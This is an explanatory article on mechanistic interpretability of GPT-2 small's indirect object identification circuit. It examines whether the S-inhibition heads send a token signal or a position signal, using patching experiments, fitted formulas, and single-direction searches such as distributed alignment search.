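# Token and position signals from S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small

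## The task, the heads involved and the two candidate signals

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task used to study how language models arrive at an answer. The sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again and stops where the other name belongs: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", which GPT-2 small nearly always prefers to "John". This model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters and has become a standard one to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's computation in terms of its internal parts.

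*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the main account of the behaviour, traced it to 26 attention heads, small components that move information from one word to another. Four of them, the S-inhibition heads, steer the model away from "John". They could pass on a name (avoid "John"), a position (avoid the second of the two names) or some mixture. It is hard to tell which, because in an ordinary sentence both signals rule out the same word.

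### The prompts and the baseline

The name that occurs once, here Mary, is the indirect object, or IO, and it is the right answer. The repeated name is the subject, or S. Its two occurrences are S1 and S2, and END is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. (A token is the unit of text the model processes; every name in these prompts is a single token.) With the labels in place:

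> When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

If A is the IO name and B is the S name, the names in the prompt and its answer follow the pattern ABBA. Swapping the names in the first clause gives a BABA prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still Mary, but S1 now comes first. Some papers leave off the answer and write ABB and BAB. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates in both orders and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Because the prompts come in both orders, a model can't solve the task with a simple rule such as "repeat the first name".

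The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next token, so the difference is positive when the model scores the correct name higher. Over 100,000 prompts the mean difference was 3.56, and IO scored higher than S in 99.3% of them. At a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

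Ranking IO above S is easier than getting the answer right, because some third word can outscore both names. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found IO ahead of S in about 99% of their own prompts but the correct name on top in only about 91%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) reported 92% accuracy in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The prompts differ, which probably explains some of the spread. The 99.3% figure is the relevant one for the S-inhibition heads, since their role concerns the choice between the two names.

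### Heads, queries and keys

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes one token at a time. Each token has a vector of 768 numbers called its residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so a head in a later layer can use the output of a head in an earlier one. This terminology follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

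Only attention heads move information between tokens. At the token where it is active, a head computes a query. It also computes a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The match between query and key sets how much attention each token receives, and the values supply the content that the head copies. A token's vector therefore never depends on later tokens. The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

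Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of the model matter. They run the model on one prompt but replace a chosen internal activation with its value on another prompt, then see how the output changes. Mueller and colleagues point out that this has an advantage over adding noise or setting a component to a constant, because the model itself produces the inserted value. But the replacement can affect everything downstream, so if patching one head lowers the logit difference, the head may act on the output directly or through several later heads.

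Path patching narrows this down to a single connection. Wang and colleagues devised it to measure the effect of one "sender" head on one chosen "receiver", such as another head's query. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on a comparison prompt and store those too.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender set to its comparison value and every other attention head held at its original value. Record what the receiver would now compute.
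4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with that recorded value inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute normally.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through another head, but leaves routes through the MLPs open. For comparison prompts, the group used the same templates with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol, in place of the IO–S–S pattern. This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition that makes the task solvable.

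### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit starts at S2, the first position where the model could detect that a name has appeared twice. Duplicate token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend from S2 back to S1. Induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) attend from S2 to the token just after S1, where previous token heads have already copied information about S1. Both groups of heads write a signal to the residual stream at S2 that the name is a repeat, along with information about the earlier occurrence.

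But the model makes its prediction at END, several tokens later. The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are active at END, where they attend to S2 and copy information from it into END's residual stream. The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then compute their queries from that stream, attend mostly to IO (0.59 on average) and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the name movers copy nearly any name they attend to, and the model's answer depends on which name that is.

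Two further groups of heads complicate measurements on this circuit. Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logits of the names they attend to. Eight backup name movers do little in a normal run but take over when the regular name movers are removed, so removing all three regular ones reduced the logit difference by only 5%. A small effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a component was inactive.

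The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the researchers replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average. One of them later applied a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which also randomises whatever the proposed explanation treats as irrelevant within the circuit. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* reports that about half of the logit difference survived, with a very wide spread across prompts. The account is therefore incomplete, but the roles it assigns are still in use. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same four S-inhibition heads and three name movers.

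### How the S-inhibition heads came to light

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. After finding the name movers, they asked whether values, keys or queries control where those heads attend. The values seemed only to copy names. The keys at IO come from early in the sentence and seemed unlikely to hold much information about the task, which left the queries at END.

They path-patched each head into the name movers' queries, one at a time. Four heads caused a significant drop in the logit difference, and those four attended from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. They then patched all four at once and measured the name movers' attention instead of the output. Attention to S1 rose and attention to IO fell. The four are called S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, S.

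The isolated circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing all four S-inhibition heads lowers it to 0.24, so the two names have nearly equal logits. Restoring a single head raises the difference to only 1.01 for 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) later used a different method to trace the name movers' inputs. It started from the same three name movers on 256 prompts and isolated the part of each earlier head's output that changes the name movers' attention scores. Most earlier heads contributed little and a few contributed a lot.

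If the mechanism works by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name as well should make the model err more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which gave the S-inhibition heads two repeated names to attend to, the share of prompts on which the model preferred S rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend predominantly to S2 on prompts of this kind, which may be why the error rate isn't higher.

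### What each signal has to match

Wang and colleagues proposed that the S-inhibition output contains a token signal, which encodes the name to avoid wherever it appears, and a position signal, which encodes the position to avoid whatever name is there. A single head could write both signals.

How could either one move a name mover's attention? For a name mover active at END, the score of an earlier token t is

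score(t) = q·k_t / √64

where q is the query at END, k_t is the key at t, and the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The 64 is the length of a query or key in GPT-2 small, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, note in their study of how these heads communicate. The root of 64 is 8, so the score is the dot product divided by 8.

The head turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum over all tokens. That sum is the same for IO and S1, so it cancels when one weight is divided by the other:

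attention to IO / attention to S1 = exp( q·(k_IO − k_S1) / 8 )

The choice between the two names therefore depends only on q·(k_IO − k_S1). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) use the same difference of keys to analyse head 10.7, one of the negative name movers.

The formula constrains the S-inhibition heads. The model computes the two keys at IO and S1, before the repetition occurs, so neither name is yet "the subject" or "the indirect object". With the first clause fixed, k_Mary and k_John each stay the same whether the sentence goes on to repeat John or Mary. The query therefore has to depend on which name is repeated, and it can favor one key over the other only by matching something in which the two keys already differ.

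A token signal works only if the name movers' keys carry the name. Otherwise, k_IO − k_S1 would have no name component, and a query against "John" would shift both scores equally. For the same reason, a position signal needs keys that carry the place. Neither requirement rules out its signal. Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of recognisable features, on these keys and found mostly features for the place or for a combination of name and place.

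### A worked example with invented numbers

Shrink each key to two numbers, a name part and a place part. Let the name part be +1 for Mary and −1 for John, and the place part +1 for the first name in the sentence and −1 for the second. (Real keys need not split so cleanly. But Makelov and colleagues compared a description that adds a name part to a place part with one that gives every name a separate vector for each place, and the two reconstructed the model's activations in nearly the same way.)

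In the ABBA prompt, Mary comes first, and John comes second and is repeated. Suppose the S-inhibition heads contribute (8, 8) to the query. The first 8 is a token signal favouring Mary's name over John's. The second 8 is a position signal favouring the first place over the second. Mary's key is (1, 1), so her score is (8 + 8)/8 = 2. John's key is (−1, −1), so his score is −2. Each signal contributes half of the 4-point difference, which gives Mary about 55 times as much attention as John.

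Next, swap the names in the first clause but keep the same query.

| First clause | Mary's key | John's key | Lead from token signal | Lead from position signal | Mary's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| John and Mary | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The token signal still favours Mary, but the position signal still favours the first position, which John now occupies. With these numbers, the two signals cancel and the name mover attends equally to both names.

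Equal strengths were an arbitrary choice. If the token part of the query is t and the position part is p, Mary's lead is (t + p)/4 in the original order and (t − p)/4 after the swap. In the original order, the queries (4, 12) and (12, 4) both give Mary the same lead of 4 as the equal-strength query, so all three produce identical attention. After the swap, (4, 12) puts John ahead by 2, while (12, 4) keeps Mary ahead by 2.

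Running the model on the swapped sentence would not separate the two signals either. John is still the repeated name, but S1 is now in first place, so the S-inhibition heads would produce a new position signal against the first place. The query becomes (8, −8) and Mary's lead returns to 4. In any normal run, S1 is both the name and the place to avoid, so we can observe only the sum of the two signals.

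To separate the effects of the token and position signals, an experimenter has to take the S-inhibition heads' output from one prompt and insert it into a run on another prompt in which name and position conflict. Wang and colleagues used this technique, called activation patching, with six sets of altered prompts.

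## The view that both signals are sent and position weighs more

Wang and colleagues concluded that the S-inhibition heads send both signals and that the position signal has the larger effect on the answer. Their evidence is the patching experiment with six sets of altered prompts, described in Appendix A of their 2022 paper. The alterations could change the repeated name, its position or both, which let them set the two signals against each other.

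In a patch, the donor is the altered prompt, which supplies the inserted output, and the recipient is the prompt the model is running on. In the examples below, the recipient is always "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### Making the donor prompts

Three transformations produce all the donors.

One variant replaces both names with random names but keeps the pattern, so "Mary and John … John" might become "Kate and Tom … Tom". The repeated name is still second, so the position signal is still correct for the recipient prompt. The token signal now refers to Tom, who doesn't appear in the recipient, so averaged over many random names it should favour neither Mary nor John.

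Another variant swaps IO and S1, giving "John and Mary … John". The token signal stays the same, but the heads should now send a position signal against the first position. Mary is in that position in the recipient prompt, so the position signal works against the correct answer.

The last donor inverts both signals by making the indirect object the subject of the second clause, as in "Mary and John … Mary". The first clause is unchanged, but the repeated name is now Mary, which comes first, so the name to avoid and its position both change.

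Inverting the token signal alone therefore requires swapping the names in the first clause and making the other name the subject, which gives "John and Mary … Mary". The repeated name is wrong for the recipient prompt, but it comes second in the first clause, as John does in the recipient.

Each of the three transformations can be applied or not, which gives eight combinations, including the untouched prompt. Only six differ in their signals, because once the names are random, "Kate and Tom … Kate" and "Tom and Kate … Tom" are equivalent: in both, the repeated name is irrelevant and comes first. The six kinds of donor are as follows.

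| Donor prompt | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Token signal | Position signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | second | original | original |
| When Kate and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Tom | second | random | original |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary | second | inverted | original |
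| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | first | original | inverted |
| When Tom and Kate went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Tom | first | random | inverted |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary | first | inverted | inverted |

The top row is the baseline, since giving the heads back their own output changes nothing.

The first clause has only two places for a name, so a position signal is either right or wrong for the recipient, and no donor has a random position. A name signal can also be irrelevant to the recipient. This difference matters for the later comparison of the two effects' sizes.

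### Why they patched whole heads

The group had found the S-inhibition heads by path patching, holding every other head fixed. In this experiment, they replaced the outputs of all four heads and let the rest of the model recompute.

They did this because the later heads affect one another's outputs. The output of a backup or negative name mover depends on earlier heads of those classes. Head 10.7, for example, normally lowers the logit difference, but its effect turned positive when Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers. Suppose a patch makes the name movers copy "John" instead of "Mary". If 10.7 were frozen at its original output, it would still suppress "Mary", and the measured result would describe a state the model never reaches on its own.

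The experiment ranks the two signals by how much they change the answer. If a later head cancels part of a change, the signal behind that change looks weaker than it was when it reached the name movers. The patch also covers routes that bypass the name movers' queries. Some of the effect may travel along these routes, since the S-inhibition heads were among the heads with a positive direct effect on the logit difference once the name movers were removed. The signals' relative strength inside the heads' output could therefore differ somewhat from this ranking.

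### The six logit differences

IO and S here are the recipient's, so a positive value means that the model still prefers "Mary".

| | Original token signal | Random token signal | Inverted token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position signal | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Inverted position signal | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

The values in both rows fall from left to right, so the name affects the preference whether or not the position signal is inverted. The values also change sign from top to bottom in all three columns, so inverting the position signal is enough to reverse the average preference regardless of the name.

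The two cells where the signals conflict are the clearest evidence of which is stronger. When the heads send the right name and the wrong position, the logit difference is −0.99, and the model on average prefers "John". When they send the wrong name and the right position, it is 1.77, and the model on average prefers "Mary". The preference follows the position signal in both cells, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a fitted formula.

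Inverting the position signal alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, while inverting the token signal alone lowers it by 1.78. These two figures are a fair comparison because both come from inverting a signal. Replacing the name with a random one lowers the logit difference by only 1.10, leaving 69% of the baseline. Comparing that 1.10 with the 4.54 would exaggerate the gap between the signals, because a random name only removes the token signal, whereas inverting the position signal pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

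In the bottom right cell, where both signals point the wrong way, the value is close to the baseline in size but opposite in sign. Four of the model's 144 heads are enough to make it favour "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", even though the rest of the model is still processing a sentence in which John is the repeated name.

### The formula, cell by cell

Wang and colleagues summarised the table with a simple sum:

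logit difference ≈ 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name. With this coding, position weighs about 2.3 times as much as the name. The reported mean error is 7% of the baseline logit difference.

That error has a pattern, which shows up when the formula is worked out for each cell.

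| Position | Token | Measured | Formula | Measured minus formula | Still left after adding 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | +0.45 | +0.17 |
| inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 | +0.33 | +0.05 |
| inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | +0.14 | −0.14 |

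The formula is too low in all six cells, by an average of 0.28. That is just under 8% of the baseline, close to the stated figure. Random scatter would put some cells above the formula and others below. The errors all go one way because the formula has no constant term, so it predicts that the two names would be equally likely if both signals were absent.

The average of the six measured values is also 0.28, which is the missing constant. Including it reduces the mean error to 0.10, about 3% of the baseline. Because each signal's scores sum to zero across the six conditions, a least-squares fit gives the same weights, 2.31 and 0.99, with or without the constant.

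The constant presumably reflects a slight preference for "Mary" that comes from parts of the model outside the four heads, since those parts still receive the original sentence. When the group removed the S-inhibition heads from the isolated circuit, a logit difference of 0.24 remained. That is about the size of the constant, but the procedures differ too much for the match to prove anything.

### Do the two effects add?

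The formula also assumes that each signal has the same effect regardless of the other. If the signals are separate parts of the name movers' query, their contributions to the attention scores add up. But the name movers then turn these scores into weights with an exponential, and later heads respond to what the name movers copy, so the signals' effects on the logit difference may not add up.

The position signal keeps nearly all of its effect when it arrives with a name that isn't in the recipient sentence. The two random-name cells, which differ in the position of the donor's name, have values of 2.45 and −1.96. This is evidence against a rival account in which the two signals don't add, because the S-inhibition heads send a single combined message, such as "avoid John in second place", that works only when name and position both match. On that account, a donor sentence about Tom would carry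 no usable message for a sentence about Mary and John, whatever Tom's position, and the two values would be roughly equal.

The most direct evidence that the effects add is that randomising the name lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by similar amounts when the position signal is intact (1.10) and when it is inverted (0.97), even though the model starts with a strong preference for "Mary" in the first case and a mild preference for "John" in the second. Inverting the position signal also has a similar effect whichever name signal is used, lowering the logit difference by 4.54 with the original name, 4.41 with a random one and 4.93 with the inverted one.

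The formula fits less well for the step from a random name to the inverted name, which lowers the logit difference by 0.68 when the position signal is intact and by 1.20 when it is inverted. Adding a third term to the formula, the product S_pos·S_tok, gives one measure of this departure from a plain sum, because the term's weight would be zero if the effects simply added. The fitted weight is −0.10, compared with 2.31 for the position signal and 0.99 for the token signal, so the departure is small, though not negligible next to the token effect.

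In the table, the token signal has larger effects where it agrees with the position signal. The steps between a random name and one that agrees with the position signal are 1.10 and 1.20, and the steps between a random name and one that conflicts with it are 0.68 and 0.97. Saturation would produce the opposite pattern, because a name mover that already attends almost entirely to one name can hardly attend to it more. Agreement between the signals may help a little, or the difference may be noise. The table has no error bars, and fitting three numbers to six averages leaves little room to test anything finer.

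Scoring random names as 0 is also an assumption, and it holds up reasonably well. Averaged over the two rows, replacing the original name with a random one lowers the logit difference by 1.04, and replacing the random name with the inverted one lowers it by another 0.94, so a random name falls about halfway between the two.

### What happens to the name movers' attention

If the S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers, these logit differences should be matched by differences in the name movers' attention. Wang and colleagues plotted that attention for two of the donors. The donor with random names, which leaves the position signal intact, shifted the attention partially. With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to S1 instead of IO and copied the wrong name. They concluded that the two signals account for the full average difference between the attention on IO and on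 S1.

The attention result ties the change in the answer to the proposed mechanism, but it is weaker evidence that token and position are the only signals. A donor that repeats the other name replaces everything the four heads write, so it would also flip any third signal that depended on which name is repeated. The attention result therefore establishes only that the heads' output as a whole is sufficient. The case against a large combined signal rests on the six logit differences. The plots also leave out the donor that inverts position alone, so the ratio of 2.3 to 1, which was measured on logits, may not carry over to attention.

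### Two later repetitions

Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment for their benchmark in 2025, with new material. Their prompts came from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, some of it shared with the original set. They left out the random names, allowed a constant, and got

logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005·S_pos + 0.768·S_tok

Fitting the 2022 table by the same method, without its random-name column, allows a fair comparison and gives 0.29 + 2.37·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok. The ratio of the position weight to the name weight is similar in both datasets, at 2.4 to 1 in the older and 2.6 to 1 in the newer. Both weights are lower in the newer fit, which also predicts a smaller logit difference for an unpatched prompt, 2.82. The constant nearly vanishes, which suggests that the leftover preference for "Mary" depends on the prompts.

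The benchmark's appendix misdescribes the third transformation, "Mary and John … Mary", as inverting only the token signal. Example prompts elsewhere in the same paper show that it inverts both. It seems very unlikely that the fit used the wrong label. With the labels as described, the variable called "position" would have been the product S_pos·S_tok, whose weight in the 2022 data is −0.10, so a weight of 2.005 makes sense only if the calculation used the right labels.

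To test whether individual heads specialise, the same team assigned each signal to every subset of the four heads, patched those heads in full, and measured how far the model's logit differences were from the formula's predictions. The position signal fitted best when assigned to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together, with a mean squared error of 2.45. For the token signal they chose head 8.10, with an error of 2.82.

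This is weak evidence that the heads divide the labour. Head 7.9 on its own fits the token signal marginally better than 8.10 does, at 2.80, and it was already in the position group. The size of an effect may also be misleading. Under their formula, inverting the token signal should lower the logit difference by about 1.5, and inverting both signals should lower it by about 5.5. A single head that carried a quarter of both signals would lower it by about 1.4 when patched from a donor that inverts both, so on those prompts it could be mistaken for a head that carries only the token signal.

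He, Wu and colleagues (2026) recently checked the fully inverted case in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. To find how few heads carry the answer, they used 2,048 pairs of prompts that differ in which name is repeated. They replaced the outputs of selected heads at END in one prompt with those from the other, the donor, and counted how often the model then preferred the donor's answer. Replacing the outputs of three of the four S-inhibition heads had this effect on more than 90% of the pairs. No single head had it on more than 7.3%, and no two heads on more than 46.6%.

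The reversal occurs on over 90% of prompts. An average of −3.16 alone couldn't establish this, because it could come from a large reversal on some prompts and none on others. The counts also fit the idea that the heads' contributions add up. If each of the four heads supplied a quarter of the 6.71 swing from 3.55 to −3.16, patching two would leave the mean logit difference at about 0.2, where the two names are almost equally likely, and patching three would bring it to about −1.5. The heads don't contribute equally, so this is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with the best pair succeeding a little under half the time. The number of heads needed is particular to this model. He and colleagues found that two were enough in five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds.

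Neither replication tests exactly what the original did. He et al. always changed name and position together, so their result supports the claim that these heads control the choice but doesn't show which signal weighs more. Mueller et al. separated the signals, so their result is the one to cite for the claim that position weighs more.

### What the averages leave out

The six values are means over 15 templates, in both name orders. The templates include sentences as different as "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" and "The store John and Mary went to had a drink. John gave it to". The ratio of 2.3 to 1 in the mean could hold on every template, or the name could matter much more on some of them, so the ratio can't be treated as a constant of the model. Individual prompts could also differ from the mean. The mean is −0.99 when only the position signal is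 wrong, but the token signal could still outweigh the position signal on many sentences.

The other large gap is that the experiment doesn't show what the signals consist of. The labels in the table describe the donor sentences. A donor has the "original token signal" because it repeats the name John, and the changed output suggests that the patch carried something about John. The experiment doesn't identify which part of the heads' output carries the name, which part carries the position, or whether the two can be separated within one head. Wang and colleagues wrote that "we do not have a complete answer" to what the two signals are. They expected most of the position signal to encode the distance between S1 and S2, since lengthening the opening of the sentence made no difference. They traced this signal to the duplicate token and induction heads, which seemed to contribute little to the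 token signal.

Later work has mostly accepted the ranking and studied how the position signal is represented. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites the same appendix for its claim that an instruction to avoid the first or second name is the "dominant part" of what the S-inhibition heads send. It then equates that instruction with detecting whether the prompt is ABB or BAB. The weights of 2.31 and 0.99 justify the word "dominant", but they don't establish that the position signal is binary in this way, because swapping the names in the first clause changes both the order of the names and the distance from S1 to S2.

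## The view that position travels along a single direction

When a sentence contains only two names, the position signal only has to indicate whether to avoid the first or the second, so a single number can carry it. The S-inhibition heads could shift END's residual stream along one fixed direction, one way to reduce the name movers' attention to the first name and the opposite way to reduce their attention to the second.

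In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched the model's activations for a single direction that carries position and found two good candidates. Merullo and colleagues (2024) instead started from the weights of the S-inhibition heads and found a few fixed vectors that those heads use to steer the name movers.

### How to patch along a direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation, such as everything a head writes. Patching along a direction replaces only one number. Let v be a unit vector, meaning a vector of length 1. The projection p of an activation on v is the dot product of the two, and it measures how far the activation points along v. The patch moves the recipient's activation along v until its projection equals the donor's:

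patched = recipient + (p_donor − p_recipient) · v

In a two-dimensional example where v is (0.6, 0.8), a recipient activation of (5, 0) has a projection of 3 on v, and a donor activation of (1, −7) has a projection of −5. The difference is −8, so the patch adds −8 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−4.8, −6.4), to the recipient's activation, which gives (0.2, −6.4). The projection on v is now −5, like the donor's, and the projection on the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is still 4. In the model's 768-dimensional residual stream, the same operation leaves the 767 dimensions perpendicular to v unchanged.

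On the single-direction view, patching along the same direction v works for every pair of prompts, whatever the names, objects and wording. This is a much stronger claim than that some v works for one pair, which is trivial to achieve. If v points from the recipient's activation to the donor's, the patch turns the first into the second, exactly as a full replacement would. Tests on held-out prompts are therefore especially important.

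### FLDD and interchange accuracy

The main measure in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* is the fractional logit difference decrease:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

On the paper's test prompts, the average logit difference before patching is about 3.3. A patch that lowers it to 1.65 has an FLDD of 50%. Lowering it to 0, where the two names have equal logits on average, gives 100%, and lowering it to −3.3, a full reversal, gives 200%. A negative FLDD means the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

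Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the name that a successful patch should produce, which in these experiments is S, the wrong answer. It can disagree with FLDD. Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference from 3 to −4 on four prompts out of ten, and from 3 to 1 on the other six. The average after the patch is −1, so the FLDD is 133%, but the model switches names on only 40% of the prompts. A third word may also outscore both names, which lowers interchange accuracy but does not change FLDD.

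Makelov, Lange and Nanda preferred FLDD because several heads contribute to the same signal, so one component can matter a good deal without changing any answer by itself. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that FLDD can be large when the model's output has barely changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50% and the model's choice is the same. The arithmetic is right, but that example starts from a logit difference of only 0.02. Starting from 3.3, an FLDD of 50% cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 5 to 1. That is a substantial change even if the answer stays the same, so it makes sense to look at both FLDD and how often the answer changes.

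### Where to search, and on which prompts

The search took place in END's residual stream just after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Anything earlier layers contribute at END must pass through this vector to reach the name movers' queries.

The prompts came from three templates, two for training and one for testing. In the training templates, two named people either have a long argument or have fun somewhere, and then one of them speaks or gives something. In the test template, they are working somewhere and one decides to give something away. The team split 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places in half, so that the test prompts shared no names, objects, places or templates with the training set. All three templates begin with "Then," and put the two names at the third and fifth tokens, though the paper reports that the results also hold when the templates are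 shifted.

Each patch in the evaluation used two prompts that differ only in the order of the names in the first clause. For example, the donor for "Then, Mary and John … John" is "Then, John and Mary … John". Wang and colleagues used the same swap to invert position while keeping the name. A successful patch should therefore push the model towards John.

### A direction from the name movers' attention

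One candidate, v_grad, comes from what the name movers respond to. A name mover's query is, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation and a constant, a matrix W_Q times END's residual stream x. Its score for the first name minus its score for the second is therefore

score(first) − score(second) = (W_Q x) · (k_first − k_second) / 8

plus a term that doesn't depend on x. The gradient of this expression is the direction in which a small change to x shifts attention most. Because the expression is linear in x, the gradient is W_Qᵀ(k_first − k_second)/8 wherever x happens to be. The rescaling step spoils this slightly, but the scale varies little from prompt to prompt, so the gradient is still a reasonable direction to use across the whole dataset.

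Makelov's team calculated the gradient for a large sample of test prompts and for each of the three name movers, then took the average and scaled it to length 1. Each key difference contains information about both the two names and the two places. A given name comes first in some prompts and second in others, so averaging should largely cancel the name information and leave whatever distinguishes the first place from the second. This makes v_grad a position direction almost by construction, but it remained unclear how much of the model's choice it controls. Because the calculation doesn't use the model's answers, a strong effect on them would be informative.

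### A direction trained on the answers

The other candidate, v_resid, comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by trial and correction:

1. Start with a random unit vector.
2. Patch along it from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt.
3. Work out which name the model should now prefer if the patch transferred the donor's position signal and nothing else.
4. Adjust the vector so that the logit difference moves towards that name, and repeat with other pairs.

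Training pushes the logit difference up if donor and recipient have the same name order, and down if the orders differ. The procedure doesn't use information about which heads write to the direction or read from it.

Half of the training pairs used the same two names in both prompts, and the other half used four different names. The pairs with different names favour a direction that works the same way for any names, because a direction that encoded "avoid John" would not help when the donor is about John and the recipient is about Kate and Tom. Using more than several hundred pairs made essentially no difference.

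DAS can overfit. When the team trained it on one template with only two names, the resulting direction had a much higher FLDD on those prompts than on new ones. They also trained a separate direction at each layer, and FLDD was highest at layer 8 and high in the layers around it. That fits the circuit, since two of the S-inhibition heads are in layer 7 and one of the name movers is in layer 10. DAS is still a standard baseline, and Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, repeat the usual warning that interchange accuracy alone cannot guarantee that a subspace is the right one.

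### What happens when the directions are patched

The table gives the results on the test prompts. The "readable" part of v_resid is the part that the name movers' query matrices can pick up.

| Patched at END after layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| v_grad | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| v_resid | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of v_resid | 127.5% | 63.1% |
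| Rest of v_resid | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the whole residual stream is the natural standard of comparison, since it transfers everything at this point that depends on the order of the names. It gives an FLDD of 123.6%. In the 2022 experiment, inverting only the position signal in the S-inhibition heads amounts to an FLDD of 128%. The order of the names therefore had about the same effect in both experiments, although the prompts and the place of the patch were different.

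Patching along v_grad changes one dimension out of 768 and yields about nine-tenths of the FLDD of the full replacement. This is probably the strongest single figure in favour of the view, because nobody trained v_grad to change the answer and its effect doesn't exceed that of the full replacement.

Replacing only the component along v_resid has a larger effect than replacing all 768 dimensions, so the other 767 must on balance pull slightly the other way. Training rewards the size of the effect, so it will find a direction that avoids this opposing pull if there is one. The paper's explanation for the gap between v_resid and v_grad is that v_resid can act through all the later heads, including the backup name movers, while v_grad was built from the attention of just three.

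The same team also trained a 100-dimensional subspace at this location, which reached an FLDD of 190% and an interchange accuracy of 89%. The full replacement already contains all the position information, yet its FLDD is only 123.6%. The excess above that level therefore reflects how strongly a trained patch can push the output, not position information that one dimension misses and 100 recover. This push is stronger than any effect END's residual stream transmits when the names only swap positions.

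With the full replacement, the model still fails to predict John on 45% of the prompts. The token signal causes some of these failures, because the patch leaves it pointing away from John.

### Checks on who reads and writes the direction

A direction could change the answer without involving the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes three checks that make this less likely for v_resid.

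The first concerns whether the name movers can read the direction. Each name mover's query matrix maps 768 numbers to 64, so the three together can respond to at most 192 dimensions of the residual stream. A random unit vector would have about half of its length inside that subspace, compared with 91% for v_resid and 98% for v_grad. As the table shows, removing the part of v_resid outside the subspace lowers FLDD by 13 points, and patching along that part alone has very little effect. A direction that DAS found in layer 8's MLP does badly on the equivalent test, which led to a dispute about one-dimensional patches in general.

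The two candidate directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.78, while two random directions in this space would typically have a value around 0.03. So a search that used only the model's answers and a calculation that used only the name movers' attention produced similar directions, though the angle between them is still almost 39 degrees.

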